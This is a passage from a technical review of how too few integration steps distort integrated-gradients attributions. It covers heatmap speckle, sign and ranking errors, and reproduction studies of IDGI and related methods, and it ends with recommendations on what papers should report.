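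Tests that change the input and measure the response are more informative. Myana and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images assembled from known parts. One of its tests deletes each part in turn, measures how far the logit falls, and checks whether the attributions rank the parts in the same order. A score of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B |
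|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.590 | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| IDGI | 0.615 | 0.688 | 0.664 |
| ERIG | 0.608 | 0.698 | 0.766 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.545 | 0.709 | 0.780 |

IDGI and ERIG beat integrated gradients on all three networks, which supports their proponents' case. But SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scores highest on two of the three without satisfying completeness, so completeness is evidently not what makes a method do well here.

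Two further checks would strengthen the case. The first is to score a map with the same value at every pixel. Because the test adds up the attributions inside each part, this map ranks parts by size. A method that gives pixels nearly equal shares could therefore do well just because deleting a larger part tends to matter more. The second check is to repeat the comparison with many more steps. If the advantage over integrated gradients shrinks, numerical error caused some of it, but if the advantage persists, the new quantity itself is probably more useful for that task.

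Nguyen proposes testing IG-Lens by disabling layers and checking whether the probability falls most at the layer by which, according to IG-Lens, the answer has become readable. Nguyen doesn't run this test in the paper.

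## What too few steps do to heatmaps and conclusions

Most readers encounter attributions through a heatmap, a list of the strongest features, or a conclusion that a study draws from thousands of them. Numerical error can change all of these, but some kinds of error distort them far more than others.

### Magnitudes, signs and rankings

In the earlier loan network, ten steps of the left rule made both attributions 10% too small, so the relative gap is also 10%. The signs and order of the features are still right, and a heatmap that divides every value by the largest one would be identical to the correct heatmap.

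Errors that cancel have the opposite effect. Take

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = −4x₁ + 9.5x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 20x₁(x₁ − x₂)

on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The left rule gives:

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40 | 5.75 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 400 | 5.98 | −0.48 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exact | 6.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

With ten steps, x₂ has the wrong sign and ranks second instead of last, even though the completeness gap is zero. With 40 steps, the gap is still zero and the signs and order are right, but the attribution of x₂ is only half its exact size.

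An attribution keeps its sign if its error is smaller than the attribution itself. Two features keep their order if their errors differ by less than their exact attributions do. Numerical error therefore tends to change the signs of near-zero attributions and the order of nearly tied features first. A photograph can have many thousands of pixels with near-zero or nearly tied attributions, so the ten strongest pixels may be correct even when many background pixels have the wrong sign.

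### From attributions to colours

The way a heatmap is drawn can make the same errors more or less visible. Suppose 45,000 background pixels have exact attributions of zero, and each computed value is off by 0.001 in a random direction. The signed errors add up to about 0.2, because most of them cancel. Their absolute values add up to 45, and a heatmap of absolute values shows the errors as a faint speckle across the background.

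The speckle is usually fainter if the heatmap adds each pixel's colour channels before taking absolute values, because errors of opposite sign then cancel.

Normalisation and clipping change how bright the speckle looks. For example, a heatmap might have values of about 0.02 on the object, background errors of about 0.002, and one pixel at 0.10 because a sample landed on a steep stretch of its integrand. Dividing by the largest value gives the object 20% brightness and the background errors 2%, which is almost invisible. If the colour scale instead stops at the 99th percentile, and that percentile is 0.02, the object has full brightness and the background errors have 10%, five times more than before. The 0.10 pixel is also clipped to full brightness, so it no longer stands out from the object.

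The location of the speckle can also mislead. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution, but bright pixels can have large errors. If the object is brighter than its background, the speckle may follow its outline and look like a meaningful explanation.

### Step counts in tests of pixel heatmaps

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, tested how the number of steps affects pixel attributions. They tried to reproduce the results of IDGI, the method that divides each change in output among pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. They used ten ImageNet classifiers, with 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified images for each, and scored heatmaps made with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps.

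These are their insertion scores for InceptionV3 (higher is better). "Blur" means the path that starts from a blurred photograph.

| Steps | Integrated gradients | With IDGI | Blur | Blur with IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.297 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.302 | 0.096 | 0.323 |
| 32 | 0.129 | 0.382 | 0.097 | 0.341 |
| 64 | 0.133 | 0.409 | 0.100 | 0.360 |
| 128 | 0.135 | 0.419 | 0.102 | 0.379 |

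Going from 8 to 128 steps raises the score of ordinary integrated gradients by 0.024 and that of IDGI on the same path by 0.224. Singhi and Kumari had predicted that IDGI would be more sensitive. IDGI treats the change in output over a step as if it came from a move along the gradient at the start of that step. This approximation is good only for short moves, and longer steps generally require longer moves.

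The number of steps can also change which method scores higher. With 8 steps, IDGI scores higher on the blur path than on the straight path for all ten classifiers. With 32 steps, it scores higher on the straight path for six of them, and the same is true of those six with 128. Researchers who compared the two paths only at 8 steps would have recommended the blur path for every classifier.

Singhi and Kumari argue that extra steps improve the result more on the straight path than on the blur path because of where the output changes. On the blur path, the image hardly changes until the last tenth or so of the steps, so most samples add little to an IDGI heatmap. On the straight path, the image brightens evenly.

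Other comparisons have the same winner regardless of step count. IDGI beats ordinary integrated gradients on the insertion score for every classifier at every number of steps, but the size of its advantage varies widely. For DenseNet169, the advantage is 0.008 with 8 steps and 0.258 with 128.

Singhi and Kumari's reproduction mostly supports the original IDGI paper, which reported that IDGI raised insertion scores in all 33 combinations tested. With 128 steps, they found an improvement in 27 of 30. The three exceptions were on the blur path, where IDGI lowered the score by at most 0.007. However, their scores for ordinary integrated gradients were much lower than the original ones. InceptionV3 scored 0.135 or 0.160, depending on how they scaled the score, compared with 0.348 in the IDGI paper. Changing the number of steps moved the 0.135 score by only 0.024, so differences in the code or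 the scoring probably explain most of the discrepancy.

They concluded from the curves for InceptionV3 that using more than about 32 steps brings little improvement. Two of their other classifiers behave differently. For ResNet152V2, the score of ordinary integrated gradients rose by 0.009 between 8 and 64 steps and by another 0.016 between 64 and 128. ResNet101V2 shows the same pattern. The heatmaps for these two models were evidently still changing at 128 steps, in ways that affected the order of the pixels.

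The study also tests "numerical instability", but without varying the number of steps. Singhi and Kumari compressed each photograph as a JPEG and measured the mean squared difference between the heatmaps before and after. IDGI heatmaps changed much less than ordinary ones. This measures sensitivity to small changes in the input, which even a perfectly computed integral could show. The mean squared difference also favours methods that produce smaller numbers, unless one normalises the maps first.

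Something closer to a numerical problem prompted the test. Guided integrated gradients had produced visibly different heatmaps on a GPU and a CPU. The two processors round differently, and the guided method compares gradients to choose which pixels to move next, so a tiny rounding difference could send it along another path. More steps wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing the number of steps separately for each input to a language model. They describe their study, *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, as the first quantitative analysis of how attributions vary with the number of steps. For image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur had already compared approximations with exact integrals in 2019, and Hesse and colleagues had measured convergence on AlexNet in 2021.

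### Step counts in studies of internal units

Several studies apply integrated gradients inside a network instead of to its input. Some of them need very few steps, but their results don't show that a pixel heatmap would be accurate with so few.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a concept such as "striped" contributes to a prediction such as "zebra". It attributes the logit to the feature maps of a chosen layer, which are grids of numbers that record where the network has detected particular patterns. The method uses the trapezoid rule with 300 steps. With only 20 steps, the concept scores had a Spearman rank correlation above 0.998 with the 300-step scores, and the mean absolute difference was below 0.002.

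The reference is good enough for this comparison. If the error falls as 1/m, the difference between 20 and 300 steps is 93% of the true error at 20. The agreement therefore says something real about concept scores, but three parts of the method make these scores easier to compute than a pixel heatmap:

- The path starts at an internal layer, so only the later layers can make the gradient vary.
- De Santis and colleagues discard negative attributions and rescale the rest to a fixed total, which removes any error that scales all of them equally.
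- Each score is a weighted sum over a whole set of feature maps, in which many individual errors can cancel.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses even fewer steps to find circuits, the small sets of connections inside a language model that are enough to perform a task. It scores each connection with a form of integrated gradients, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and checks whether the reduced model still behaves like the full one. With two steps, the method found a poor circuit for a task that involves comparing numbers. Using 3 to 50 steps gave similarly good circuits on all three tasks, and the paper uses five.

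It also states that its scores are not accurate estimates of the effects they stand for, but that this matters little for this purpose because only the choice of connections has to be good enough. Someone who wanted to report that one connection accounts for 12% of an effect could not rely on the same test.

In their pathway study, Liu and colleagues examined rankings more closely. They ranked the 16,384 routes that a signal can take from one hidden neuron in a handwritten-digit classifier through the next two layers to the output. They compared the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 routes with those from a 512-step calculation. At 64 steps, the overlap was above 90% on the vast majority of images.

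With eight steps, the completeness gap was already below 1%, but on 179 images all of the neuron's routes had a contribution of exactly zero. With 16 steps, this happened on 38 images, probably because the neuron was active only on a short stretch of the path and no sample fell there. A reader who saw only the gap would have had no reason to suspect that the neuron was missing.

These step counts don't carry over to larger networks. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues report relative gaps for the class "pill bottle" of 1.8% with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. Each figure is the gap of an average over the class's 50 images, so gaps of opposite sign can cancel, and the typical gap for a single image may be larger.

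*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* shows how too few steps can turn a finding into a null result. The study trains language models to make choices for fictional characters, then asks the models to describe the preferences behind those choices. It attributes both tasks to the outputs of small add-on modules in the network and measures how similar the two sets of attributions are. The two sets are more similar in models that describe their preferences accurately than in models that don't.

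With one step, the 95% interval for this difference includes zero (see the earlier table), so a researcher who computed one gradient per input would have had no clear evidence of the difference.

A further experiment supports the finding without relying on the integration. It switched on randomly chosen parts of the add-on modules and measured how much of the full modules' effect returned. More returned in the models with accurate self-descriptions, which suggests that these models use more of the same mechanisms for both tasks. This is good evidence for the general conclusion, but it doesn't show that the main estimate of the difference, 0.26, is accurate.

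### Is the speckle numerical or real?

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often look noisy, with bright dots scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant. This noise has two explanations, which call for different remedies.

According to *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, approximation error in the sum causes high levels of noise in heatmaps and false insights into how a network decides. The paper's better-placed sample points raised insertion scores by up to 20%, which fits this explanation.

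The gradients themselves also fluctuate, so even an exact integral would be noisy. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* argues that the straight path introduces fine texture and noise too early, causing erratic gradients that accumulate in the heatmap. It proposes a path that adds the image's dominant structure first and the details later. This changes the integral instead of computing the same one more accurately.

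*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) traces much of the problem to the saturated part of the path, after the output reaches 90% of its final value. It computed attributions separately for the parts before and after that point. Attributions from the earlier part ranked features more faithfully than those from the whole path, as measured by removing features and observing the output, and were less sensitive to noise added to the input. The saturated part adds little to the total, but it can add large positive and negative amounts to individual pixels. This supports the second explanation if the integrals were accurate. Otherwise, the improvement could come partly from leaving out numerical errors made in the saturated part.

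Walker and colleagues treat saturation and approximation error as separate problems, each with its own remedy. That seems right, but the two are connected, because a gradient that fluctuates rapidly is also hard to integrate.

A simple model shows how both the exact integral and the error from using too few steps can contribute to speckle. Suppose the path consists of 100 equal stretches, and a background pixel's integrand has an independent random value on each, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The exact integral averages all 100 values, so its standard deviation is s/10, and this part of the speckle would remain even with perfect integration. A sum with ten steps averages only ten values, so its standard deviation is about 0.32s.

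| Steps | Standard deviation | Share of variance that more steps would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32s | 90% |
| 25 | 0.20s | 75% |
| 50 | 0.14s | 50% |
| 100 (one per stretch) | 0.10s | 0% |

In this model, both sides of the dispute are right, but at different step counts. The noise is mostly numerical error at ten steps, and only the real noise remains at 100. The two are harder to separate in trained networks, but we can still test for numerical error by increasing the number of steps and checking whether the speckle disappears.

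A fair test of whether speckle fades with more steps keeps everything else fixed. The user computes signed attributions with, say, 50, 200 and 800 steps, and draws all three heatmaps on one colour scale. If each heatmap had its own scale, speckle could seem to fade just because the brightest pixel had changed. It also helps to measure the speckle, for example as the mean absolute attribution in a patch of plain background.

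Speckle that shrinks as steps are added is numerical error. If the same pixels keep the same signs and sizes from 200 steps to 800, the speckle is almost certainly part of the exact integral, and only a different path or method will remove it. A second check is to compare the left and midpoint rules at 200 steps. They sample different points on the path, so a pattern that changes between them comes largely from the sampling.

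The published evidence doesn't settle how much too few steps distort heatmaps in general. Sotoudeh and Thakur found attribution errors of 25–45%, large enough to be visible, in runs that had passed a completeness check. But Singhi and Kumari's InceptionV3 results suggest that extra steps would not bring ordinary integrated gradients close to IDGI's insertion score. Between 32 and 128 steps, the score for ordinary integrated gradients rose only from 0.129 to 0.135, while IDGI reached 0.419. Insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they are an indirect measure of speckle.

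Plots of gradients along the path also can't show whether speckle in a heatmap is real or comes from sampling error. The spectral paper includes such plots for a photograph of a water tower and describes noisy gradients accumulating along the whole straight path. Such noise would produce real speckle in an exact integral and sampling error in a coarse one.

The extent of the problem in published work is also unknown. Singhi and Kumari write that most earlier papers overlooked the number of steps, but don't say how many papers did. None of the studies discussed here recomputed other researchers' published heatmaps with more steps, or counted how many papers state their integration rule, step count and completeness gap.

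### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the calculation and to judge its accuracy. For a paper that shows heatmaps or draws conclusions from attributions, that means:

- the output (logit or probability), the baseline, and the layer where attribution begins;
- the quadrature rule, the number of steps and the numerical precision;
- the relative gap before any rescaling, as a median and a high percentile over all inputs;
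- how much individual attributions change when the number of steps doubles;
- how the heatmap combines colour channels, treats signs, clips and normalises;
- the main result, recomputed with at least twice as many steps.

Papers from 2026 show that much of this can be reported briefly. The spectral paper reports the 200 steps mentioned earlier and the one exception, a method that used 15 iterations. It also gives each method's baseline, including the blurred, adversarial and random ones, and its pseudocode shows that its own method uses the left rule. A comparison between methods also needs the completeness gap and the effect of doubling the step count for each one, because 200 steps may be plenty on one path and too few on another.

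Achara and colleagues state which calculations they didn't run and which ones their total leaves out, so readers won't mistake the reduction in points for a measured speed-up.

A single step count for a whole paper can also be misleading if the paper studies several networks. Wang and Atanasova avoid this by plotting the gap for each language model and choosing that model's step count from the plot. *GNN-VIEW* plots the convergence of the input rankings next to the convergence of the gap, which is useful because the tool's users mainly want to know which inputs matter most.

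The introspection study's table is a good model for the last item on the list. It gives the main difference and its confidence interval at every step count, so readers can see that the interval already excludes zero with three steps but the estimate roughly triples when a fourth is added.
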